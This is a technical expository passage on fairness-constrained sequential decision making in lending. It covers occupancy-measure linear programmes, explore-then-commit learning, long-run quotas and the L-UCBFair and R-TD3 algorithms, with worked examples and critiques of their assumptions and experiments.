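If applicants fall into a few types and the lender knows how each type responds to a loan or a refusal, it can find the best fair policy exactly by solving a linear programme (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), without searching for a multiplier. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, by Wen, Bastani and Topcu (first posted in 2019, published in 2021), shows how. In their model, the state describes one applicant, who belongs to a majority or minority group and returns to the bank round after round, whereas in Yin and colleagues' model the state describes the whole population.

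### A separate reward for the applicant

The bank's reward $r(s,a)$ is its profit. Wen and colleagues add an *individual reward* $u(s,a)$ for the applicant, which in lending is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The two can come apart. A risk-averse bank may turn down people about whom it has little data, even if they repay as often as everyone else, and banks often have less data on minorities. The fairness constraint therefore applies to $u$. For a member of group $g$, let

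$$U_g(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, u(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0 \text{ in group } g\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so $U_g$ is an average approval rate in which early rounds count most. Demographic parity then means $|U_{\text{maj}} - U_{\text{min}}| \le \epsilon$ for a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

Equal opportunity is the same condition, but it averages only over people who are qualified at the start. It leaves out anyone who becomes qualified later, such as in year three, and still counts anyone who stops being qualified. This is awkward in a model designed to let decisions change people. If most of the minority start out unqualified, the rule protects few of them, even if many qualify later.

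A fair policy always exists if $u$ depends only on the decision, because the bank can approve everyone with the same probability. If $u$ also depends on the state, a fair policy may not exist. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, members of the majority receive an average reward of 1/2 and members of the minority receive nothing, whatever the decision-maker does.

### The linear programme

The group averages are not linear in the policy. Approving more people today changes who applies tomorrow, so the approval probabilities of different rounds multiply. The remedy, a standard one for CMDPs, is to optimise over *occupancy measures* instead. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a random applicant spends in state $s$ and receives decision $a$:

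$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\Pr(s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a) + \gamma \Pr(s_1 = s,\, a_1 = a) + \gamma^2 \Pr(s_2 = s,\, a_2 = a) + \dots\right].$$

Every expected discounted total is a weighted sum of these numbers. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability that an applicant starts in state $s$, and $p_{\text{maj}}$ and $p_{\text{min}}$ for the groups' shares of the population. The problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

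subject to

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',$$

$$\left|\frac{1}{p_{\text{maj}}}\sum_{s \in \text{maj}}\sum_a x(s,a)\,u(s,a) - \frac{1}{p_{\text{min}}}\sum_{s \in \text{min}}\sum_a x(s,a)\,u(s,a)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The first set of constraints balances the flow by requiring the time spent in a state to equal the time that applicants bring to it by starting there or arriving from other states. The fairness constraint is also linear, since a bound on an absolute value can be written as two linear inequalities. It assumes that nobody changes group, so time spent in majority states belongs to people who began in the majority. For equal opportunity, the state must also include whether the applicant was qualified at the start. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

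To illustrate the programme, suppose that the groups are equally large. Everyone in the majority has good credit and keeps it, while everyone in the minority starts with poor credit. A loan to someone with poor credit has a probability of 1/2 of giving them good credit from the next round on, and a refusal changes nothing. The bank earns 1 on a loan to someone with good credit and loses an average of 2.2 on a loan to someone with poor credit. Let $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

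Under the flow constraints, each unit of time spent lending to minority applicants with poor credit produces two units of time with good credit. The bank thus pays 2.2 to earn 2, so without a fairness rule it refuses all minority applicants forever.

| Share of the minority's time | No fairness rule | Gap at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor credit, loan | 0 | 0.3 |
| Poor credit, refusal | 1 | 0.1 |
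| Good credit, loan | 0 | 0.6 |
| Good credit, refusal | 0 | 0 |

With the rule, the bank lends to applicants with poor credit three times out of four ($0.3/0.4$). The average approval rate is 0.9 for the minority and 1 for the majority, and the bank's average reward per round falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

Wen and colleagues solved the programme for a loan model with a finite number of credit records and a tolerance of 0.01. The constraint reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 and the return from 0.69 to 0.68.

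### Policy search and the loan experiment

Wen and colleagues' main experiment has continuous credit records, so it needs another method. The bank's belief about an applicant's chance of repaying is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A repayment adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a default adds 1 to $\beta$. A refusal adds 0.1 to $\beta$, because they assume that it damages the applicant's finances. They fitted the starting values to American credit scores, which gives an average repayment chance of about 76% for white applicants and 50% for the minority group, which combines Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Before the experiment begins, each white applicant receives ten loans and each minority applicant receives seven, so that the bank knows less about the minority.

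The method adapts *cross-entropy* search. It draws many candidate policies at random, simulates each and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the best ones. While too few candidates meet the fairness limit, the best are those with the smallest gap. Once enough meet it, the best are those among them with the highest return. The search may end at a policy that is only locally optimal. The method guarantees only that, with enough simulated trajectories, any policy it outputs meets the fairness limit with high probability.

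Wen and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. A race-blind bank ignores group membership and has no fairness constraint. An "optimistic" bank imposes fairness as if its decisions never changed anyone's credit record. A "conservative" bank requires a policy that stays fair however the records change, which in this model means approving everyone with the same probability. The tolerance was 0.1.

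| Policy | Return (demographic parity) | Gap | Return (equal opportunity) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Policy search | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Fairness appears to lower returns by only 0.3% here, but the returns seem to be on a different scale from the reward that Wen and colleagues define. Fifty loans of size 1 at their interest rate of 17.3%, all repaid, would earn only 8.7. The order of the four policies is therefore a safer finding than the size of the reduction. Planning ahead hardly mattered for equal opportunity, since the optimistic bank came within 0.01 of the same gap. Wen and colleagues also set the harm from a refusal by hand because they lacked data that follow borrowers over time, and they say they did not aim to study a real-world scenario.

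### Explore, estimate, commit

So far the bank has known $P(s' \mid s,a)$. If it doesn't, Wen and colleagues have it *explore then commit*. Each episode follows a new applicant for $T$ rounds, without discounting. For the first $N_0$ episodes the bank approves applicants by coin toss, whatever their record. This treats the groups equally, because $u$ depends only on the decision, and it generates data on both decisions in every state. The bank then estimates each transition probability by counting:

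$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{times that } s' \text{ followed } s \text{ and } a}{\text{times that } a \text{ occurred in } s}.$$

Finally it computes the best policy for $\hat P$ and uses it in all remaining episodes. It computes that policy with a tolerance of $\epsilon/2$ instead of $\epsilon$. After enough exploration, the estimate of each group's average is off by at most $\epsilon/8$ with high probability, so a gap of $\epsilon/2$ in the estimated model is at most $3\epsilon/4$ in reality. The number of exploring episodes that secures this is

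$$N_0 = \frac{128\, T^4\, |S|^2\, R_{\max}^2\, \log(2|S|^2|A|/\delta)}{x_0^2\,\tilde\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $x_0$ is the occupancy of the rarest state-action pair during exploration. The accuracy $\tilde\epsilon$ is the smaller of the fairness tolerance and the loss of return the bank will accept. The horizon appears as $T^4$ because the proof allows an error in the probabilities to grow in proportion to $T^2$ over an episode, and halving a statistical error takes four times as much data.

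With ten states, two actions, 50 rounds, rewards of at most 1, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tilde\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ applicants, even if exploration visits all state-action pairs equally often. That is millions of times the world's population. In their test, Wen and colleagues explored for 100 episodes and then committed to a policy for 900, and the constraint held throughout. But the bank in that test estimated only the parameters of the Beta distributions, not a full table of transition probabilities.

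Over $N$ episodes, regret grows no faster than about $N^{2/3}$, although it is measured against the best policy at the stricter tolerance of $\epsilon/4$. Exploration also harms applicants in a way that the fairness measure does not capture. A coin toss gives loans to half of the people who are likely to default, and in Liu and colleagues' model each default would lower the borrower's score.

### Fair in the model, unfair in the town

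The linear programme computes the gap from the transition model, so a wrong model can make an unfair policy look fair. Suppose the bank in the example with good and poor credit believes that a loan repairs a poor record with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 1/10. It lends to applicants with poor credit 75% of the time and calculates a gap of 0.10. Far fewer of them move up to good credit than it expects, so the actual gap is 0.19. To stay within the limit, the bank would have to lend to them about 87% of the time.

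Optimisation tends to make such errors worse. The bank picks the most profitable policy whose estimated gap is small enough, and overestimating how much borrowers will improve makes a more profitable policy look fair enough. The optimistic bank in the loan experiment failed in a related way because it assumed that records never change. Its actual gap was 0.079 when the tolerance was 0.05, and 0.052 when the tolerance was 0.025.

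Checking realised approval rates would eventually reveal the error, but under a cumulative constraint the bank has to wait for much of the trajectory to pass, and by then it has already refused the early applicants.

### Parity in every round, with an unknown model

In the same example with a correct model, the gap averages 0.1 but is 0.25 in the first year, 0.16 in the second and just under 0.10 in the third. Deng and colleagues require fairness in every round, so a tolerance of 0.1 per round would rule out the gaps in the first two years. A bank that approves the whole majority would have to approve at least 90% of the minority in the first year.

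Their lender also has less information. It sees an applicant's group and score but not whether the applicant would repay, so it must treat applicants with the same group and score alike. In terms of occupancy measures, this requirement sets two ratios equal, which makes the constraint quadratic. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a five-minute limit per problem.

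The lender estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting, separately for each group, and keeps learning as it optimises. It adds a bonus to each decision's estimated reward, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ up to a cap, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried decision $a$ in state $s$. This favours rarely tried decisions. In each round, the lender also loosens the fairness limit to allow for errors in its estimates, because the search might otherwise exclude the best truly fair policy for appearing unfair under the estimated model.

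By contrast, Wen and colleagues tighten the tolerance to $\epsilon/2$, which protects applicants during learning but lowers the bank's return. Deng and colleagues' allowance protects the return, but early applicants bear the risk. For equal opportunity this risk can be large, because the allowance grows roughly with the inverse square of the lowest estimated chance that an applicant will be qualified in the next round. If that chance is 0.1, the allowance is about 300 times as large as for demographic parity. When data are very scarce, the formula sets the allowance to 1, which amounts to no constraint.

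After an initial period, both the loss of return and the average violation per round shrink in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$, where $k$ is the episode number, so reducing either by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many episodes. The proof assumes that an applicant can move from any state to any other in a single round, and that the best fair policy sometimes refuses people with the highest scores and sometimes approves those with the lowest. It also needs training data on whether each person would have repaid, which a real lender learns only about the people it approves.

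Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated white and Black borrowers with five score levels, over eight rounds and up to about 262,000 training episodes. At a given return, it produced smaller violations than a fixed penalty on the squared gap, and its results varied less between runs. The starting scores came from real data, but Deng and colleagues chose how scores change after a decision and made the lender's profits differ sharply between the groups, even for people with the same score and qualification.

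### Quotas in the long run

In *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use a quota instead of comparing groups. The process must spend at least a fraction $q_s$ of its time in each state $s$ in the long run. In one example, the state is the make-up of a company's workforce. People resign at random, so the company cannot keep its staff diverse at every moment, but it can aim for a diverse staff much of the time.

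The objective is the average reward per round over an unlimited future. Maximising it is again a linear programme in occupancy measures, which now add up to 1 without discounting:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a), \quad \sum_a x(s,a) \ge q_s.$$

The starting distribution no longer appears because Ghalme and colleagues assume that the process is *ergodic*, meaning that under every policy it can reach every state from every other and its long-run behavior does not depend on where it began. Lending can easily violate this assumption. In the example above, if the bank always refuses an applicant with poor credit, that applicant's credit stays poor forever. An average over an infinite horizon also gives no weight to any finite period, so a company could go twenty years without a diverse workforce and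 still meet its quota.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Ghalme and colleagues assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. Their algorithm is related to the multiplier update. The number of draws it needs grows with the number of state-action pairs, with $1/\epsilon^2$ and with the square of the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

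It may be uncertain whether a quota is attainable at all. Ghalme and colleagues give a case with two states and a single action, which leads to the second state with probability $\alpha$. The process then spends a share $\alpha$ of its time there, so a quota of 0.30 for that state is attainable only if $\alpha \ge 0.30$. If 310 of 1,000 simulated steps lead to the second state, the quota looks attainable, but a true $\alpha$ of 0.29 could easily produce the same count. They solve this by adding a low-reward action that sends the process to a random state, which guarantees that modest quotas are attainable. A server that shares its time between clients might have a similar action, but a company can't reset its workforce to a random composition.

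### From one applicant to a whole population

All these methods fill in a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state. Five score levels and two groups make ten applicant types, so with two decisions the table has 200 entries. The table is this small because the model follows one person at a time. Following one person is enough if applicants do not affect one another, because the chance that a random member of a group is in a given state then equals the expected share of the group in that state.

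Modelling one applicant at a time is not enough if the bank has a fixed lending budget, so that lending to one person means refusing another, or if the approval rule depends on the current make-up of the population. Wen and colleagues extend their model to joint decisions about $k$ people, but the number of states grows exponentially with $k$. For 100 applicants of ten types, there are $10^{100}$ states. Tracking only the number of applicants of each type still leaves about four trillion.

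If the state consists of the exact proportions of each type, the number of states is infinite, and a lender will almost never see the same population twice. Nearly every count is 0 or 1, and the table contains no information about populations the lender hasn't seen. To learn anything, the lender has to assume that similar populations react in similar ways. Yin and colleagues do this in L-UCBFair by assuming that transitions depend linearly on known features.

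## A population whose reactions are unknown: L-UCBFair and R-TD3

L-UCBFair is a learning algorithm for a lender that never sees the same population twice and does not know how people will react to its decisions. Yin and colleagues built it for their constrained problem, in which the expected sum of $g$ over $H$ rounds must be at least $c$. They also tried R-TD3, a neural-network method that needs fewer assumptions but has no guarantee.

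As before, the state is the population's joint distribution of features, labels (here, whether a person would repay) and groups. The action is a classifier, which in the experiments is a pair of cut-off scores. If a higher score always means a better chance of repayment, a lender that cares only about accuracy loses nothing by using cut-offs.

### Learning on real applicants

A lender can't observe how a hypothetical population would respond to a rule the lender hasn't used, so Yin and colleagues, unlike Ghalme and colleagues, do not assume a simulator. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns *online*, from the people it decides about. It runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds, keeping its policy fixed during each episode and revising it afterward. Wen and colleagues' bank instead explored for a while and then committed to one policy. L-UCBFair is also *model-free*, meaning that it estimates the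 long-run value of a decision directly, without first estimating the transition probabilities.

A learner that starts out ignorant can't promise to meet the constraint every time. Yin and colleagues therefore measure how far it falls short in two respects. Write $V_r^\pi$ and $V_g^\pi$ for the expected totals of $r$ and $g$ over an episode under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Then

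$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\right), \qquad \text{Distortion}(K) = \max\left\{0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(c - V_g^{\pi_k}\right)\right\}.$$

The paper's introduction uses "distortion" for total disparity, but the formula counts only the shortfall below the threshold. Distortion is a soft violation, so episodes can offset one another, as they can in regret.

### One episode of L-UCBFair

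At the start of each episode, the lender estimates two functions for every round $h$. $Q_{r,h}(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect from round $h$ to the end of the episode if it applies classifier $a$ to population $s$ and then follows its policy. $Q_{g,h}(s,a)$ is the same total for fairness utility. The lender assumes that each function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. For every earlier episode, it adds the reward from round $h$ to its current estimate of the total reward from round $h+1$ on, given the population that resulted. It then uses least squares to find the weights for $Q_{r,h}$ that best fit these sums. Each estimate depends on the one for the next round, so the lender starts with the last round and works backwards. It estimates $Q_{g,h}$ the same way, using fairness utility instead of reward.

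Like Deng and colleagues' lender, this one then adds a bonus for rarely tried decisions, here to both estimates. The combination of least squares and a bonus comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, who studied problems without constraints. The bonus is

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{m}},$$

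where $\Lambda$ is a matrix that summarises the features tried so far and $m$ is roughly the number of past observations that bear on this combination of features. A classifier with 100 relevant observations gets a bonus of $\beta/10$, and one with only four gets $\beta/2$. No estimate may exceed $H$, the largest total possible.

Next comes the policy. With a finite list of actions, the lender could score each one by $Q_r + \lambda Q_g$, where $\lambda$ is the current Lagrange multiplier. Cut-off scores are continuous, so L-UCBFair divides the range of possible classifiers into $M$ regions and scores the centre of each. It picks region $i$ with a probability proportional to

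$$\exp\left(\alpha\left(Q_{r,h}(s,I_i) + \lambda\, Q_{g,h}(s,I_i)\right)\right),$$

where $I_i$ is the centre of the region, and then draws a classifier uniformly from within that region.

This *softmax* rule is the main idea of *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022). L-UCBFair extends that paper's algorithm from finitely many actions to continuous ones. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest score, would jump whenever a small error reversed the order of the top two actions. If two regions score 5.0 and 4.9 and $\alpha = 10$, the softmax rule chooses the first with a probability of 73%. If the scores swap, that probability falls to 27%, whereas under a greedy policy it would fall from 100% to 0%. The proof needs this smoothness because it must control the errors in reward and in fairness separately,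 and a jump in the policy could change both a great deal while hardly changing their weighted sum. But $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $K$, so in a long run the choice is almost greedy.

After the episode, the lender updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\left\{\lambda_{\max},\; \max\left\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\left(c - \hat V_g^{k}\right)\right\}\right\}.$$

The bank that alternated between policies A and B used almost the same update. The differences are that $\hat V_g^k$ is an estimate and that $\lambda$ has a cap. Yin and colleagues set the cap at $H/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the margin in Slater's condition. (One step of their proof uses $2H/\kappa$, which is also the cap in Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, so that is the safer choice.)

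For demographic parity, the lender can bound the margin before knowing how the population reacts. Approving everyone with the same probability keeps the disparity at zero in every round, so the margin is at least $H - c$. With ten rounds and a threshold of 9, the margin is at least 1, and a cap of 20 is enough. For qualification rate parity, the lender has no such policy available in advance, because the margin depends on how people respond.

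### Optimism about fairness

Because the bonus applies to $Q_g$ as well as $Q_r$, the lender overestimates the fairness of classifiers it has rarely tried. In the first episode it has no data, and a bonus as large as the theorem requires raises both estimates to their maximum $H$ for every classifier, so the lender chooses among the regions at random. The multiplier also stays at zero, however large the actual disparity, because $\hat V_g = H$ is above the threshold. The estimate begins to fall only when $m$ exceeds a number on the order of $d^2$. Like Deng and colleagues' lender, which loosened its fairness limit while data were scarce, this one exposes early applicants to more unfairness while it learns.

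In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) subtract the bonus from the constraint estimate instead of adding it. Their algorithm combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of the quantity that must stay above the threshold, and it uses a new policy only if the pessimistic estimate meets that threshold. With high probability, it satisfies the constraint in every episode, so no episode has to compensate for a violation in another.

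Their learner must begin with a known policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, and it falls back on that policy while its estimates of safety are still uncertain. A lender bound by demographic parity has such a policy in the equal-probability rule, though using it could be expensive. The guarantee also increases the regret bound by a factor of about $dH^2/\kappa$. With five features, ten rounds and a margin of 1, the factor is 500. Because average regret shrinks with the square root of $K$, the lender would need 250,000 times as many episodes to reach the same bound on average regret. Their method also assumes a finite set of actions.

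### How quickly the bound shrinks

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and distortion both grow no faster than about $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, leaving out logarithms and the effect of the multiplier's cap. Ghosh and colleagues had proved the same order for finitely many actions. The number of possible populations does not appear, so it can be infinite. Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall in fairness utility per episode:

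$$\frac{\text{Distortion}(K)}{K} \;\lesssim\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{K}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this bound. With ten rounds, five features and a constant of 1, it is 0.5 after 5 million episodes and 0.25 after 20 million. If the threshold is 9, the shortfall can't exceed 9, so the bound is uninformative until about 15,000 episodes have passed. Yin and colleagues' synthetic experiment had 100 rounds and 64 features produced by the network, which raises that number of episodes to about 2.6 billion. They trained L-UCBFair for 2,000 iterations, so the theorem doesn't account for its performance there, which is evidence about the simulation.

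The earlier guarantee by Bai and colleagues limits hard violation, which suits fairness better, but it covers only finitely many states and actions, and its rates are worse. The designer can trade regret against violation, and if both grow at the same rate, that rate is $T^{5/6}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds.

Extending L-UCBFair to continuous classifiers adds computation that the bound does not reflect. The theorem requires the distance from any classifier to the centre of its region to shrink in proportion to $1/K$. The number of regions, $M$, therefore grows as $K^2$ with two cut-off scores and as $K^{10}$ with ten groups. The bound hardly changes, because it depends on $M$ only logarithmically, but the lender has to compute a score for every region in every round.

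### What the lender must already know

Yin and colleagues' theorem leaves only part of the dynamics unknown, although their paper's title refers to "unknown dynamics". It assumes that the population reacts the same way in every episode. If borrowers respond to a refusal differently after a recession, old data will bias the regression. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, by Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, allows rewards and transitions to drift if the total change stays within a budget.

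The theorem also needs many episodes, and in the experiments each one begins with a population in a randomly chosen state. Ghosh and colleagues, whose proof Yin and colleagues adapt, assume that every episode begins in the same state, or at least that the starting states come from one distribution. This fits a bank that opens branches in thousands of similar towns, but a lender with one town can't return its residents to their circumstances of ten years earlier. The lender could count each decade as an episode that begins where the last one ended, but then its policy would be compared with the best policy for the population it had already affected, so any damage from the first decade would lower the standard for the second.

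The most demanding assumption is that the problem is a *linear Markov decision process*. This means that reward, fairness utility and transition probabilities are all linear in the known features:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s').$$

In the simplest case, the features are positive and add up to 1. Each $\mu_{h,i}$ can then represent a scenario for next year's population, and $\phi_i(s,a)$ is the probability of that scenario. Suppose credit records mostly improve in one scenario and mostly deteriorate in the other. The lender does not know what the population looks like in either, but it must already know the odds of each, such as 70 to 30 or 40 to 60, for every current population and every pair of cut-off scores. In practice, how a lending rule changes those odds is a large part of what a lender would want to find out.

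Yin and colleagues' simulated populations do not satisfy this assumption. The present state and the classifier fully determine the next state, which can take infinitely many values. A weighted sum of $d$ fixed distributions can put all its probability on one state for at most $d$ choices of that state, so no finite number of features is enough. In a preprint of the paper, Yin and colleagues concede that real-world dynamics are linear only in a space with infinitely many dimensions, which no computer can handle. The regression may still work well if the value of a population varies smoothly with its make-up, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

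Small departures from linearity also matter. For problems without constraints, Jin and colleagues show that if the true transition probabilities lie within a distance $\zeta$ of a linear model, the regret bound gains a term of $\zeta dHT$, or $\zeta dH^2$ per episode, which more data does not reduce. With an error of $\zeta = 0.01$, five features ($d = 5$) and ten rounds ($H = 10$), the per-episode term is 5, half of the highest possible return.

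L-UCBFair also has to be given its features. To obtain them for the experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 data points that they had collected with a random policy before L-UCBFair began to learn. If each round is a year, collecting that much data would take 100,000 years of lending by randomly chosen rules. L-UCBFair needs no simulator once it has its features, but the experiments used one to obtain them.

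The network learned features that predict the current round's reward and fairness utility, but its training did not require them to predict the next state. Two classifiers with equal profits and equal disparity today could therefore have the same features even if one raises qualifications and the other lowers them. L-UCBFair could then never learn to prefer the one that raises them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they simply assume the transitions are linear in the learned features, and that this assumption is stronger than the theorem's.

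Finally, although the lender does not know how the population will react, it must observe the whole state, including how many of the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where these repayment labels are hidden.

### R-TD3 and its rising weight on fairness

R-TD3 drops the linear assumption. It uses TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). One neural network, the actor, chooses the action, and two others, the critics, estimate its value. The critics learn from the lower of their two estimates, which counteracts the learner's tendency to favour actions whose value it has overestimated. The actor changes less often than the critics, so it learns from more stable estimates.

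TD3 can't handle constraints, so Yin and colleagues give it a single objective that combines loss and disparity:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\left(1-\tfrac{t}{H}\right)\left(1-r(s_t,a_t)\right) + \tfrac{t}{H}\,D(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

In an episode of 100 rounds, disparity has a weight of 0.01 in the first round, 0.5 in the fiftieth and 1 in the last, when profit no longer counts. The increasing weight is meant to let the lender depart from parity early if that leads to a better population later.

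Yin and colleagues call this a time-dependent Lagrangian relaxation, but the weight follows a fixed schedule and does not respond to violations as a Lagrange multiplier does. The threshold $c$ does not appear anywhere in R-TD3, so the algorithm enforces no limit on disparity. A designer who wanted a stricter policy would have to adjust the schedule by trial and error.

The schedule also changes which trajectories count as fair. Over ten rounds, a disparity of 0.5 in each of the first two rounds adds 0.15 to the objective, while the same disparity in each of the last two adds 0.95. The cumulative constraint counts both equally. R-TD3 gives the lender a strong reason to leave the population in a good state, which the cumulative constraint does not. However, R-TD3 gives the earliest applicants hardly any protection.

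### A population that copies what pays

To test both methods, Yin and colleagues needed a population that responds to decisions. They took one from evolutionary game theory, in which people imitate the more successful members of their own group. If $q$ is the share of a group that is qualified, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average payoffs to qualified and unqualified members, the share in the next round is

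$$q' = \frac{q\,W_1}{q\,W_1 + (1-q)\,W_0}.$$

Everyone prefers acceptance to rejection. Becoming qualified takes effort, so among accepted people, the unqualified are better off. The same equation describes both groups, which may differ only in where they start.

Suppose a qualified person's payoff is 3 with a loan and 2 without, and an unqualified person's payoff is 4 with a loan and 1 without. Half the group is qualified at the start. One lender approves everyone, and another approves 70% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. The reward is the share of the population that is both qualified and approved (the true positives).

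| | Qualified in round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Reward in round 1 | Total reward over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 50% | 24% | 7% | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Selective | 50% | 89% | 99% | 0.35 | 5.9 |

Approving everyone earns the highest reward in the first round, because the reward does not penalise loans to unqualified people. But when everyone gets a loan, people no longer benefit from becoming qualified, and soon hardly anyone is. The selective lender earns 0.15 less in the first round but more than twice as much overall.

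Yin and colleagues' synthetic experiment has the same structure and runs for 100 rounds per episode. Scores follow a normal distribution around 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people in both groups. The main baseline, Myopic-Fair, considers only the current round and minimises the average of its loss and disparity. It drove both groups towards having no qualified members. L-UCBFair learned to drive them towards full qualification and had a lower average loss. The result was similar when Yin and colleagues replaced demographic parity with equal opportunity or with *equalised odds*, which requires the groups to have equal acceptance rates among both qualified and unqualified people.

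Yin and colleagues conclude that planning ahead leads to higher utility and greater fairness, but their figures support the claim about utility better. In the synthetic experiment with demographic parity, Myopic-Fair's disparity never exceeded 0.002 in any state shown. L-UCBFair's average disparity per round declined during training but stayed above about 0.1. Since their disparity is a squared gap, 0.1 corresponds to a gap in approval rates of more than 30 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from exploration and the random choice of cut-offs. Still, a lender that approves everyone has perfect demographic parity even as it makes the population less qualified, so the constraint alone is no reason to prefer L-UCBFair's policy. L-UCBFair's advantage came from a reward that depends on keeping people qualified.

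According to the preprint, L-UCBFair's cut-offs also settled at averages of 0.49 for one group and 0.38 for the other, although the two groups were identical.

Squaring the gap also weakens the objection that a cumulative constraint treats brief, severe inequality the same as long, mild inequality. Without squaring, a gap of 0.5 for two rounds and a gap of 0.1 for ten rounds both add up to 1. Squaring changes the totals to 0.5 and 0.1, so the brief, severe gap uses five times as much of the allowance.

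### Real features and invented reactions

The second set of experiments used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records. Here "qualified" means earning more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. In each round, Yin and colleagues reweighted the records to simulate a population with a given share of qualified people, then retrained a logistic regression whose output served as the score. The relation between features and income therefore comes from real data, but people's reactions to decisions still come from the evolutionary model. Episodes lasted 150 rounds.

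The four short-sighted baselines were Myopic, which minimises the current round's loss, Maxmin, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off, and a "Fair" version of each that weights disparity equally with loss. These baselines widened the gap between the two groups' qualification rates, and Myopic-Fair's disparity grew over time. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 raised both rates and had lower average losses, as in the synthetic experiment.

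The two learned policies nevertheless allowed larger disparities in individual rounds. In the plots for demographic parity, the largest disparity in any state was about 0.005 for Maxmin-Fair, 0.07 for Myopic-Fair, 0.17 for L-UCBFair and 0.81 for R-TD3. The preprint calls R-TD3's violations of the constraint "prominent". The paper gives no value of $c$ for these experiments, so the results do not show whether either method met a cumulative limit.

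All these comparisons test a method that plans ahead under a fairness rule against methods that don't plan ahead, so they can't separate the effect of fairness from the effect of planning. One experiment separates them by comparing R-TD3 with ordinary TD3, which also plans ahead but gives disparity no weight. It uses the Adult data and demographic parity, with a reward of 1 for each true positive and 0.8 for each *true negative*, an unqualified person whom the lender refuses. R-TD3 moved the population more quickly towards equal qualification rates and accumulated less disparity over the 150 rounds. It also accumulated more loss, so in this experiment fairness lowered the return even for a lender that planned ahead.

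With the same reward and data, R-TD3 showed no clear advantage over the short-sighted baselines, which Yin and colleagues call a negative result. The reward for true negatives probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiments. A short-sighted lender with this reward approves only people whose chance of being qualified is above about 44%, so it already gives people a reason to become qualified, and planning ahead has less to correct. In the synthetic version of this task, R-TD3 generally brought the population closer to full qualification than the baselines did.

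Whether acceptance discourages people from becoming qualified is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between lending and university admissions, for example. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan to someone likely to repay raises their score on average. If that model is right, a lender that learned to be selective in Yin and colleagues' simulation would hold such borrowers back.

### Qualification rates as a target

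Qualification rate parity can only come from a change in the population, so the short-sighted baselines can't optimize for it, but methods that treat the problem as sequential can. With true positives as the reward, both L-UCBFair and R-TD3 learned to equalize the two groups' qualification rates in the synthetic population, and R-TD3 had the lower average loss. In the preprint's earlier version of this experiment, which rewarded true positives and true negatives equally, R-TD3 reached a better equilibrium than L-UCBFair did.

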